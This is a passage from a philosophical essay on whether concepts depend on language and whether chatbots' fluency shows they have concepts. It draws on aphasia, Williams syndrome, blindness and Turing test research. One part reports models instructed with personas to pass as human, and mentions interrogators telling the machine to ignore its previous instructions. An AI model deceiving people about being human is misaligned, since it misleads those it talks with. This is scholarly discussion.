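The findings also count somewhat against the prerequisite view, on which language does not explain why a thinker has concepts in the first place. For SEVEN and FALSE BELIEF, language seems to be a large part of the explanation. A defender can treat them as she treats PURGATORY, as concepts that people learn through language with the help of concepts they already had. The box task supports this reply, since the homesigners understood that a set has an exact number before anyone had given them a way to find it. But she has to accept that people learn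 some ordinary concepts this way, not only exotic ones from books and sermons.

### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition that usually involves mild or moderate intellectual disability. In the 1980s and 1990s Ursula Bellugi and her colleagues described adolescents with the syndrome who spoke at length in grammatical sentences and used rare words. One eighteen-year-old with an IQ of 49 gave a lively description of an elephant, but drew one as scattered parts that were unrecognisable without the labels. Textbooks soon presented the syndrome as a case of intact language with impaired thought, and Fedorenko and colleagues still describe the language of people with the syndrome as close to typical.

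Later work made the contrast smaller. Children with Williams syndrome usually start talking late. In the 1990s Annette Karmiloff-Smith and others found that older children and adults with the syndrome made mistakes with complicated sentences and, in French, with the gender of unfamiliar nouns. Their grammar is often about as good as their overall mental age would predict. It looked intact partly because researchers compared it with drawing and other spatial tasks, which people with the syndrome find especially hard, or with the speech of people with Down syndrome, who often have particular trouble with grammar. Their speech is still more impressive than much else they do, but the syndrome is no longer a good example of perfect language without understanding.

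Susan Johnson and Susan Carey's 1998 study is more useful here because they asked about particular concepts. The adolescents and adults with Williams syndrome they tested knew roughly as many facts about animals as typical children of the same mental age, around ten. But they answered questions about what it is to be alive or to die more like six-year-olds. Young children often connect being alive with moving or being active, and only later think of it as something bodies do by eating, breathing and growing.

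Someone like this can use "alive" in conversation for years without any listener noticing a difference. Philosophers will disagree about whether she has the concept ALIVE but a poor conception of it, or has the different concept that young children use. Either way, a listener who judged by her vocabulary would overestimate how much biology she understands.

### Colour words without colour

People can also speak fluently about things they have never experienced. A person born blind learns to say that blood is red and grass is green, and uses colour words as grammatically as anyone. In 1690 John Locke described a blind man who decided that scarlet must be like the sound of a trumpet. Recent research suggests that blind people generally know much more about colour than this man did.

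Blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, *Consensus Paper* reports, and they can reason about what causes things to have their colours. They agree with sighted people more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour serves no purpose, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*. This makes sense because a stop sign needs a particular colour to do its job and a mug doesn't. Blind people also share some of sighted people's odder associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

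In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny looked for the limits of this knowledge. They asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, texture and colour. The groups agreed fairly well about everything except colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes some differences between the blind and the sighted, including one about size. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

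Blind people did not do best on colour, even though it is the property that sighted people find easiest to put into words. This suggests that they do not learn about animals' appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people work out what animals look like from what kind of animal each one is. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and is shaped rather like a bird.

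The brain evidence is mixed. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which people judged how similar colours were from their names alone. Activity tracked the similarities in a visual area in sighted people and in areas associated with language in blind people. But *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports no especially large differences between the two groups anywhere in the cortex for animals or for words such as "sparkle" and "flash".

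Theories of concepts differ on whether a woman born blind can have the concept RED. Peacocke's condition for having it includes being disposed to judge that something is red on seeing it, and she can't meet that. A representation theorist could say she has the concept, since she thinks about red things *as* red. An ability theorist might say that she has most of the relevant abilities but lacks one. Many philosophers would say that when she calls a coat red, her word means what it means for everyone else because she relies on people who can see. They call this *deference*, and sighted people often do it too, as when someone talks about elms without being able to tell one from a beech. A listener would have no good reason to think she was talking nonsense, but couldn't tell from her conversation which of these abilities she had.

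### Whether language is for thinking

Fedorenko and colleagues use evidence of this sort to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication. They call a group of areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, the *language network*. These areas respond when people listen, read, follow signing, speak or write. They respond most to sentences, less to lists of words and least to made-up words, which suggests that they process both grammar and word meaning. If people think in language, these areas should be active during thought, and serious damage to them should stop people from thinking. Both predictions have failed. In brain scans, the network shows almost no activity while people do sums, solve logic problems, read computer code or consider what someone else believes. People with severe aphasia can still do many of these things.

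They also argue that having language does not guarantee being able to think well, citing Williams syndrome, schizophrenia and brain damage that impairs reasoning but leaves language intact. Because the early work on Williams syndrome has been corrected, this evidence is weaker than the evidence from aphasia.

Their remaining evidence comes from languages themselves. Common words tend to be short. Languages also tend to keep grammatically connected words close together, which makes sentences easier to say and follow. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between connected words add up to 13. Japanese-style word order would give 15, and two mixed orders that languages rarely use would give 20 and 22. Noam Chomsky argued that a system full of ambiguous words can't have developed for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that listeners can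 usually tell the intended meaning from context, so speakers can reuse short words for different meanings with little confusion. They add that our thoughts don't seem ambiguous to us.

This is good evidence that communication has shaped languages, but it has little bearing on whether concepts depend on language. Arabic numerals are easy to write and read, and people also think with them. A system can be well suited to communication and still be the source of some of its users' concepts.

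Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies that language isn't *for* anything, any more than art is. He holds that it creates thoughts, which people use primarily to communicate with themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the three men with aphasia, unless the part of language that creates thoughts can survive the loss of grammatical speech and comprehension. Varley and colleagues could not rule out a similar possibility, that a single system builds structures for both language and arithmetic, and that the men's brain damage had cut off only language's access to it. If so, calling that system "language" would not support Davidson or Sellars, who were talking about what people learn from each other.

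*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raises a more serious objection, that two abilities can rely on separate parts of an adult brain even if one helped the other to develop. The tests given to people with aphasia also cover only some of the ways language might influence thought. Fedorenko and colleagues can partly answer the point about development, because the separation already exists in children of about four. But they list as an open question what happens between six months and three years, when children learn their first words and are very difficult to scan. A language-first philosopher would expect the important changes to happen in those years.

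So brain scans of adults don't refute the language-first view. The homesigners are a bigger problem for it. They keep track of money, hold down jobs, tell stories about sheep and know when a number has changed, and it would be unreasonable to say that they do all this without concepts. Yet no one trained them in a language, which Sellars thought parents must do. His followers could call homesign a language, and they may be right, but each homesigner largely made that language instead of learning it, and needed something to say before making it. Davidson's view fits the homesigners better, because he required communication and they have communicated plenty with their families. But his view would have to be about communication by any means, including invented gestures, rather than about speech.

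The claim that *all* concepts come from mastering a language therefore looks false. Some still might, and this is fairly plausible for concepts of exact numbers above four.

### Good at language and good at thought

Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, used the same research on the brain to distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. *Formal* competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. *Functional* competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people intend. "The glasses is fragile" is a formal mistake. "The glass is fragile, so pack it under the dumb-bells" has no formal mistakes but shows a serious failure of functional competence. *Large Language Models* (2023) summarises the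 distinction as being good at language versus being good at thought.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of early 2023 had surprisingly good formal competence and patchy functional competence. Models have since become much better at functional tasks, so that judgment is partly out of date, but the distinction still explains why a listener can misjudge a speaker. Listeners notice grammar and vocabulary first and assume that reasoning lies behind them, but in humans much of that reasoning relies on different parts of the brain.

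But the distinction between formal and functional competence does not separate speakers who have concepts from speakers who lack them. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts knowledge of word meanings as part of formal competence. Knowing that fragile things break easily is then partly formal competence, and it is also a large part of what an ability theorist means by having the concept FRAGILE. Nor does poor functional competence show that a speaker lacks concepts. Someone who packs the glass under the dumb-bells may know that it is fragile and have failed to think ahead.

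In people, fluent speech is still excellent evidence of thought, as the Cartesian view holds. Everyone in these studies who spoke fluently had a great many concepts, including the people with Williams syndrome and the people born blind. Fluency is weaker evidence that the speaker has the same concept as the listener behind a particular word, such as "alive" or "red", or can reason well with it. A *lack* of fluent speech is poor evidence of a lack of concepts, as S.A.'s subtractions show. Descartes took the silence of animals to prove, or at least make it likely, that they do not think. By that reasoning, a stranger who knew nothing of S.A.'s history might have concluded the same about him before seeing him do subtraction with a pencil.

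## What the Cartesian view licenses about language models

Descartes thought that no machine could reply fittingly to whatever anyone said in its presence. In 2026, chatbots do this every day. A good chatbot will keep answering sensibly as the customer with the wine glass asks whether sand would protect it better than bubble wrap, mentions that she wants it to break in a fight scene, and then changes the subject to her grandmother's hip. Millière and Buckner write that language models can converse fluidly on almost any topic. The models can also do things that few people can. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* mentions that an OpenAI model recently disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. If apt speech is a certain sign of thought, it seems that chatbots think.

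### What recent Turing tests found

Most controlled evidence about how well machines converse comes from the Turing test. In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by undergraduates and paid online participants. They later ran 396 games that lasted a full fifteen minutes. Some models received only short instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a *persona*, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules,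 such as turning part of a user's statement into a question. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the human. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
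| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it competed against.

These games were in English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is much less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Judges were right in 17 of their final verdicts, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. They often treated colloquial Finnish as a mark of a human writer, but of the 23 verdicts that explicitly relied on it, only two were right and 15 were wrong. The model's instructions helped it by telling it to match the length of the human's answer. The sample of 36 games is also too small to rule out that judges have a modest ability to spot the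 machine.

Machines are worse at passing as human in speech than in writing. *Human or Machine?*, a 2026 study of spoken dialogue, found that people could tell humans from machines about 73 per cent of the time.

But Descartes asked for apt replies, which is different from passing for a person. A chatbot that began every conversation by announcing that it was a machine would lose every Turing test, but it could still give apt replies for hours. In Jones and Bergen's games, one of the more reliable signs of a human was *not* knowing something that any AI would know. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) had argued that chatbots were unlikely to pass because their makers aim for exceptional performance, while the test rewards ordinary human mistakes. The persona results show that a page of instructions can overcome this obstacle, but they support Kabbach's account of what the test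 rewards. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

The interrogators were also fairly undemanding. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Those who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions were the most accurate, but few did. Some who judged ELIZA to be human explained that no AI would be so rude. In everyday use, people ask chatbots about almost anything, so this use is better evidence that chatbots can meet Descartes's standard than a pass in a Turing test.

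### Granting thought or giving up a premise

Applied to a chatbot, Descartes's inference is short:

1. Whatever replies aptly to whatever anyone says has thoughts.
2. The chatbot replies aptly to whatever anyone says.
3. So the chatbot has thoughts.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Descartes set the standard for the second premise at the dullest people, who also misunderstand questions and make things up, so the fact that chatbots sometimes invent facts or fail at easy puzzles is a weaker objection to it than it may seem. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and burst into tears because of something an imaginary friend said, and nobody doubts that they think. Calling the inference a fallacy goes a little too far, because some failures are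 evidence. If a chatbot regularly advised people to post wine glasses loose in an envelope, that would be a reason to doubt that it had the concept FRAGILE, though a poor reason to doubt that it had any concepts at all.

Descartes's reason for the first premise was that no arrangement of parts could converse. Chatbots can converse, so that reason is false, but the premise may still be true. Descartes could keep it by supposing that God gives a soul to each network that becomes good enough at conversation, but his only evidence would be the conversation. Anyone who wants to keep the premise without appealing to souls needs a new reason for it.

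The obvious way to infer thoughts from apt replies is to argue that having thoughts is the *best explanation* of the replies. We usually reason about each other this way. When a stranger on a train says that her suitcase has a vase in it and asks for help lifting it down gently, the best explanation is that she thinks the vase might break. But such an inference depends on how much worse the other explanations are, and it can't make the first premise certain.

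### How far fluent talk should move us

Suppose that someone who hasn't yet heard a system talk thinks it is equally likely to have concepts or to lack them. Suppose also that a system with concepts has a 0.9 chance of being fluent. What she should conclude if the system turns out to be fluent then depends on the rival chance, which is the chance that a system *without* concepts would be fluent.

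Imagine 2,000 such systems, of which 1,000 have concepts and 1,000 don't. Of those with concepts, 900 are fluent. If the rival chance is 0.001, one system without concepts is fluent too, so 900 of the 901 fluent systems have concepts, or 99.9 per cent. If the rival chance is 0.6, there are 600 fluent systems without concepts. Then only 900 of 1,500 fluent systems have concepts, or 60 per cent. In symbols, with C for having concepts and F for being fluent:

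P(C | F) = P(F | C) P(C) / [P(F | C) P(C) + P(F | not C) P(not C)]

Starting from other opinions gives other results:

| Probability of concepts before hearing it talk | Afterwards, if the rival chance is 0.001 | Afterwards, if the rival chance is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 14% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 93% |

A sceptic and an enthusiast who read the same conversation end up agreeing if the rival chance is tiny, but if it is 0.6, the sceptic can still put the probability that the model has concepts at 14 per cent and the enthusiast at 93 per cent. This may be one reason why people who use the same chatbots disagree so much about them.

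More conversations of the same kind add less evidence than one might expect, because they aren't independent. If some process without concepts produced the first conversation, it would very probably produce the next nine as well. At a rival chance of 0.6, one fluent conversation multiplies the odds that the system has concepts by 1.5. Ten would multiply the odds by about 58, and raise someone's confidence from 50 per cent to 98, only if they were independent. To learn more, one has to ask for something that a process without concepts would be unlikely to manage.

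All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the rival chance. Measuring it would be hard because it would require a collection of language models already known to lack concepts.

### Whether training on human text is a rival explanation

For Descartes, the chance that a speaker without concepts would be fluent was close to zero, because no one had ever met a fluent speaker who wasn't human. The chance is arguably higher for language models, because they learn from text written by people who used concepts. Those people put "fragile" near "glass" and "careful" because they knew what happens to a dropped glass. A network that picked up enough of these patterns might talk sensibly about fragile things without thinking of anything as fragile. Engineers also keep adjusting the network until it is fluent, which makes its fluency less surprising even if it has no concepts.

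On the other side, training explains how the network became fluent, but not what it does when it replies. Schooling explains why a child can do long division, but that is no reason to doubt that she can do it. Children also learn to talk from people who already have concepts. If a network learned to predict talk about fragile things by acquiring the concept FRAGILE, then its training explains how it got the concept. An alternative explanation would have to show how the network could produce the same talk without the concept. The comparison with tracing is also weaker than it looks, because someone who can only trace maps can't use one to tell a visitor the quickest way to the station.

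How likely such an alternative is depends a good deal on the conversation. "Careful, it's fragile" follows mentions of wine glasses so often that a system could easily produce it from patterns of words. But suppose the customer has to send the glass, a dozen eggs and a cast-iron pan in one crate that will spend half the journey upside down. An apt answer has to keep the pan off the glass and the eggs in both positions, and probably few people have ever written about that problem. Patterns of words might still yield the answer, but they would have to reflect weight, position and breakage so closely that it becomes hard to say what the system lacks. A rival chance of 0.6 seems reasonable for five minutes of small talk but much too high for hours of varied problem-solving.

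The chance that a rival explanation accounts for a system's answers also depends on one's theory of concepts. An ability theorist who sees a system draw the right conclusions about fragile things in one unfamiliar case after another will think it has most of what the concept FRAGILE requires, and so will give a rival explanation little chance. On Fodor's theory, correct inferences never guarantee that a system has the concept, so that chance could be high even when the answers are excellent.

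### Block's lookup machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now called Blockhead, that would converse perfectly with no intelligence at all. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) quotes his description of the "very large and clever team" that builds it. The team writes down a good reply to everything a judge might say. The machine only looks up what the judge has typed and prints the reply stored beside it, so the team has done all the thinking. In a version that *Representation in large language models* (2025) mentions, the replies are those Block's aunt Bertha would give. Block's example shows that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, as well as on what they are.

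A Blockhead's talk would be evidence of other people's concepts and not of its own, but no chatbot could be a Blockhead because its lookup table would be far too big. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that the table would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for 100-word conversations in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, while LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights.

Language models memorise some text, and people have got them to reproduce passages of *Harry Potter* word for word. But Millière and Buckner cite research showing that models can memorise only a limited amount, and that they write things that aren't in their training text. A stored table can't give answers it doesn't contain. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, so you can't use it to look up 13 × 12. Networks can progress beyond memorising. *Does ChatGPT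 Have a Mind?* (2024) describes one that learned to add as we do on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. It first memorised the sums it had seen, then acquired a general method, and then lost the memorised answers.

Descartes argued that a machine has too few parts to converse. One could reverse his argument and say that chatbots do converse but have too few parts to store their conversations, so they must work out their replies by some more general method. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) argues similarly that the human mind is not a lookup table, because people can pass a Turing test and nobody could pass one with a lookup table in practice. A general method of replying to anything sounds much like the "universal instrument" that Descartes called reason.

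The argument shows that the system uses a general method, but not that it thinks. Pascal's adding machine also works out its answers by a general method, and it doesn't think about numbers. Ruling out a lookup table therefore removes only one way of being fluent without concepts. Suppose someone had set the rival chance at 0.6, with 0.2 for stored replies and 0.4 for everything else. Once she rules out stored replies, her rival chance falls to 0.4, and the probability that the system has concepts rises from 60 to 69 per cent.

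The most serious remaining rival explanation is what Millière and Buckner call interpolation. On this view, models produce new sentences by blending familiar examples, so they should do well on questions that resemble many in their training text and badly on questions that don't. Sceptics point to problems that models solved in one wording and failed in another. This is a reasonable worry about any particular success, but as models solve problems that nobody had solved before, the sceptic has to stretch the idea of resemblance further. People also solve new problems partly by seeing how they resemble old ones.

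### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever think that all this weighing of explanations starts in the wrong place. They begin with things that anyone can observe when using ChatGPT. Ask it for the capital of France, and it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, and you tell it that the author was Gareth Evans, it admits the mistake and corrects what it said. They then add several links between one mental ability and another:

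- Whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how they combine into sentences.
- Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it.
- Answering a question is an action, actions come from intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals.
- Whatever can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

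"Going Whole Hog" defends the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. The paper treats each step in the argument as reasonable, just as it is reasonable to assume that someone who is acting intends something. It doesn't claim that having a mind consists in behaving in these ways. The first step, that ChatGPT understands words, is enough to give it concepts on most theories, because nobody could know what "fragile" means without being able to think of things as fragile.

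Everyone can see that the word "Paris" appears on the screen, but the claim that ChatGPT *understood the question* looks more like an explanation of what we see, and that explanation is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever can answer that we don't treat people this way. If a passer-by says "Paris", we take it that he understood us without examining his brain first. They also devote a chapter to arguing that such descriptions of ChatGPT are neither loose talk nor pretence. But drivers say that a satnav "thinks we're on the side road" and "wants us to turn left", and hardly anyone concludes that it has beliefs and desires. A chatbot can do far more than a satnav, which makes such descriptions much more natural, but that doesn't settle whether they are literally true.

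The links also support arguments in the other direction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. If answering requires intentions, they can conclude that ChatGPT never really answers anything. The links show that these mental states probably come together, so it would be odd to say that a chatbot understands every question and has no beliefs, but they don't show whether it has all of them or none.

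### What a clever horse can teach about chatbots

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, argues that behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a language model is intelligent. He was responding to researchers at Microsoft who had given GPT-4 tests inspired by psychology and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child points to where someone will look for the cookies, or a crow bends a piece of straw to fish food out of a bottle, we conclude that they are thinking. Grzankowski points out that we rely on much more than the behaviour, because we also know that children and crows are related to thinking adults by evolution and that their brains resemble adult brains in important ways. This lets us dismiss the idea that they are only sophisticated mimics. We lack such knowledge about a language model, and we know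 that it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so passing the same tests may not show that it is thinking.

This fits the earlier calculation, because background knowledge keeps the rival chance low for children and crows. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people recognised each other's minds long before anyone studied evolution or brains. That is true, but even in 1668 Cordemoy could see that the people around him had bodies like his own and had grown up from babies, and nobody has comparable background knowledge about a chatbot.

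Grzankowski compares language models with Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in the early twentieth century. When asked for 7 × 2, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators tested him with and without blinkers, with and without a crowd, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answer. Hans succeeded when the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to tiny movements people made without realising it.

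The story supports Grzankowski's warning but also suggests a limit to it. The investigators found out what the horse was doing by changing the conditions and watching his behaviour, without looking inside him. So a well-designed behavioural test can distinguish a thinker from a mimic. This is harder with a chatbot, which may have been trained on descriptions of the test. That is one reason Grzankowski prefers evidence from inside the models, which he thinks does show real signs of intelligence.

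### Speaking freely

Noam Chomsky's reading of Descartes suggests that chatbots may not have passed the speech test. Chomsky uses the term *creative aspect of language use* for the ability to say new things that suit a situation but are not determined by it. A woman looking at a wine glass might say that it is fragile, that it needs a wash, or that her sister gave it to her. A friend could find any of these remarks appropriate without having been able to predict which one she would make. In 1959 Chomsky used this point against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a set of responses to stimuli. Chomsky argued that a stimulus doesn't explain a remark if we can identify the stimulus only after hearing the remark.

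*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* argues, as Carchidi did in 2024, that language models lack this sort of creativity. A model produces nothing until it receives an input, and then always responds unless its makers have arranged otherwise. Its replies have become more appropriate with each generation because engineers have fitted them more closely to what people want. On this view, that makes the model a better device but doesn't make it freer. The paper applies the same reasoning to *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because they still act on goals and data from outside. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture was a response to an input, just as small talk is.

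The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. In the *Discourse*, Descartes asked for fitting replies to what someone says, and people who give such replies are also responding to an input. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The paper rightly says that randomness is not freedom, but then the difference between people and models depends on the claim that nothing fully causes what people say. The paper's main support for this claim is that nobody has found full causes, and that assuming they exist would beg the question. But the brain is complicated, so we would expect such causes to be hard to find even if they existed.

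Even if the claim about freedom is right, it isn't evidence that a model lacks concepts. According to the paper, the model that produced the disproof would be unfree even if it could know or understand that the disproof was correct. Similarly, a butler who spoke only when spoken to, and always said what his employer wanted to hear, would still know that the glasses on his tray were fragile.

### Which concepts a chatbot could share

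Even if a chatbot's conversation shows that it has concepts, it doesn't follow that it has the same concept as we do behind each word. The research on people born blind showed that someone can talk fluently about colours without having seen any, and a chatbot that works only with text has never seen red, had a headache or dropped a glass. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

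A chatbot might still share such concepts through deference, which means relying on better-informed speakers. In Hilary Putnam's example, deference lets people talk about elms even if they can't tell an elm from a beech. In 1979 Tyler Burge applied the idea to thoughts as well as words. He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the man accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, growing up among people who also use "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. There his remark would have been true, and he would have been thinking with a different concept. If Burge is right, what a person is thinking depends partly on how other people use their words.

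Patrick Butlin applies this idea to a medical chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and advises them. On his account, the chatbot has the concept RASH only if it can represent rashes themselves, not just the word "rash", and can combine that representation freely with others, as the generality constraint requires. He thinks a chatbot could do both. It can find out what is wrong with people only if it keeps track of their actual symptoms. Representing swelling in the same way whether it is in an ankle or an abdomen would also be useful, because the chatbot could then apply the same information about swelling to either. The chatbot has never had a rash or a headache, but Butlin treats this as another case of incomplete understanding, like that of Burge's patient. Its conception of headaches would be very different from a sufferer's, but it could still share the concept.

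Butlin denied that GPT-3 could do the same. He holds that what a system represents depends on the function its makers gave it, and GPT-3's makers built it only to continue texts. To correctly name Richard I as the king of England before John, it need only represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. People can use GPT-3 to answer quiz questions, but this doesn't change its function, just as using a shoe to prop a door open doesn't change what the shoe was made for.

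This part of Butlin's argument is open to question. If keeping track of what breaks helps a system predict what people will write about glasses, representing breakage helps it perform even a purely textual function. Today's chatbots are also trained to do more than predict text, so their functions may be closer to those of Butlin's medical chatbot. A model's success depends on more than words if engineers reward it for running code or correct diagnoses, but its function may only be to please people if engineers reward it for answers people like.

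However, deference can only add to the concepts a speaker already has. Burge's patient already knew what pains and joints were, and he meant to use "arthritis" as his doctor did. A parrot that squawks "arthritis" hasn't borrowed the concept from anyone. It would therefore be circular to use deference to show that a chatbot has any concepts at all.

The Cartesian inference is most convincing for concepts like TUESDAY, because someone who can talk correctly about Tuesdays has most of what it takes to have that concept. It is less convincing for HEADACHE, because a chatbot could at best have that concept the way someone who has never had a headache might, by relying on people who have. RED may be somewhere in between, at least for a model that can also take in photographs.

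## What the prerequisite view licenses about language models

On the prerequisite view, nothing can use language in the full sense without having concepts. Applied to a chatbot that writes "That glass is fragile", this supports two arguments with opposite conclusions:

- The chatbot means something by its words. Nothing can do that without concepts. So the chatbot has concepts.
- The chatbot has no concepts. Nothing can mean anything by its words without them. So the chatbot means nothing by its words.

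Both arguments are valid and share their second premise. They differ in their first premise, which needs separate support. Cappelen and Dever make the first kind of argument when they start from the claim that ChatGPT understands questions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the second kind, but the condition they say is missing is the right intentions, not concepts.

The prerequisite view rules out only a chatbot that means what it says but has no concepts. A chatbot could mean what it says and have concepts, do neither, or have concepts without using language in the full sense. People tend to overlook the last possibility. A model might think of glasses as fragile, and use that thought to predict text, without telling anyone anything.

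On the prerequisite view, the probability that the chatbot means something also can't be higher than the probability that it has concepts. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that it means something but only 30 per cent confident that it has concepts has made a mistake, which she could correct by raising the 30 or lowering the 80. The chatbot's fluency doesn't determine which she should change, because the prerequisite view doesn't specify how likely a system without concepts is to be fluent.

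Sceptics and enthusiasts can both easily argue in a circle about whether a chatbot has concepts. A sceptic may say that it has none because it only strings words together, and then defend that claim by saying that it has no concepts. An enthusiast does the same by assuming that the chatbot *answers* questions, since on the prerequisite view answering already requires concepts. Both need evidence other than fluency. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* looks for such evidence in models' internal representations and in their dispositions to act.

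### Browning's four conditions

Jacob Browning, a philosopher at Baruch College, uses Kant to argue that language models don't know what they are talking about. He makes the argument in "Intentionality All-Stars Redux", the opening essay of the collection *Communicating with AI* (2026), and explains it in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*. Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean the way thoughts are about things. Browning takes from Kant the question of how our thoughts can be about a world that exists independently of us, and finds four conditions in Kant's answer: formal competence, rationality, a grasp of an objective world, and a unified self.

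He doesn't mind people saying that language models "understand" in the loose sense of being good with words. He also allows that animals can meet some of the four conditions and so have a partial kind of intentionality. But he thinks that anything that used language as well as these models do, and meant what it said, would have to meet all four.

### Formal competence

Someone who understands "The red box is on the blue cube" has to connect red with the box and blue with the cube, and keep track of which is on top. Noam Chomsky and others have thought that this takes something like a logical engine in the mind. Browning leaves open whether people have such an engine, but he holds that a speaker needs the ability, since someone who muddled these connections would not be saying anything definite.

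He says that early language models, given a story in which a man bites a dog, almost always changed it so that the dog bit the man, as is usual in ordinary text. He considers negation one of language models' weakest points even now. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its wording but can make a true sentence false. He cites research on a method for telling, from a model's internal activity, which statements it treats as true. The method failed when the statements contained negations, though the fault may be in the method rather than the model.

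Browning's verdict on formal competence is hard to maintain in 2026, because language models have solved open problems in mathematics with proofs that a computer program has checked line by line. If a proof drops one "not" or confuses two variables, the checker rejects it. A system can try again after each rejection, so an accepted proof doesn't show that the model never makes such mistakes. But people don't always get negation right either. Most readers take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" as sound medical advice, although it literally means that one should ignore all head injuries, however trivial. Anyone who can find a long proof, even after a few false starts, has a good deal of formal competence.

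### Rationality

The second condition comes from Daniel Dennett, who holds that something has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent explains its behavior well. A dog that runs round a tree to cut off a squirrel seems to want the squirrel and believe the squirrel will go left. Browning requires a speaker to be rational in this way because an assertion is a purposeful act that draws on what the speaker believes.

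Dennett also urged researchers to look for simple, killjoy explanations of clever behaviour. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of their direction and the number of steps they have taken. Ants that scientists put on stilts before the journey back walked past the nest, because each step took them further. Some crows bend wire into a hook to get food out of a tube, but according to Browning they did not use hooks on other problems that a hook would solve.

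Browning thinks that language models have a similar weakness. They can explain a concept but are worse at planning with it, and their beliefs are inconsistent. He adds that they don't store their beliefs as a set of sentences they are committed to. This is hard to reconcile with Dennett, who denied that a believer needs an inner sentence for each belief. Perfect consistency is also too much to require, since a careful author believes every sentence in her book and also believes that the book contains a mistake.

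The complaint about planning is already out of date. Models now work as agents, and they often finish software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. During such a project, a tool may be missing, or an old part of the program may not work as labelled. An agent that kept to a fixed routine would then fail, like the ants on stilts that walked past their nest. One that finds another way to the same goal is behaving rationally by Dennett's standard. This is true even though the goal usually comes from the person who set the task, because Dennett's test concerns only how a system pursues its goals.

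### A grasp of an objective world

"That glass is fragile" is true or false because of the glass, whatever anyone says about it. Browning therefore requires a speaker to grasp that the world is independent of what anyone says, and to have some idea of how things in it behave. Children get such an idea early. If someone pauses a film of moving billiard balls, children can say roughly where a ball will end up.

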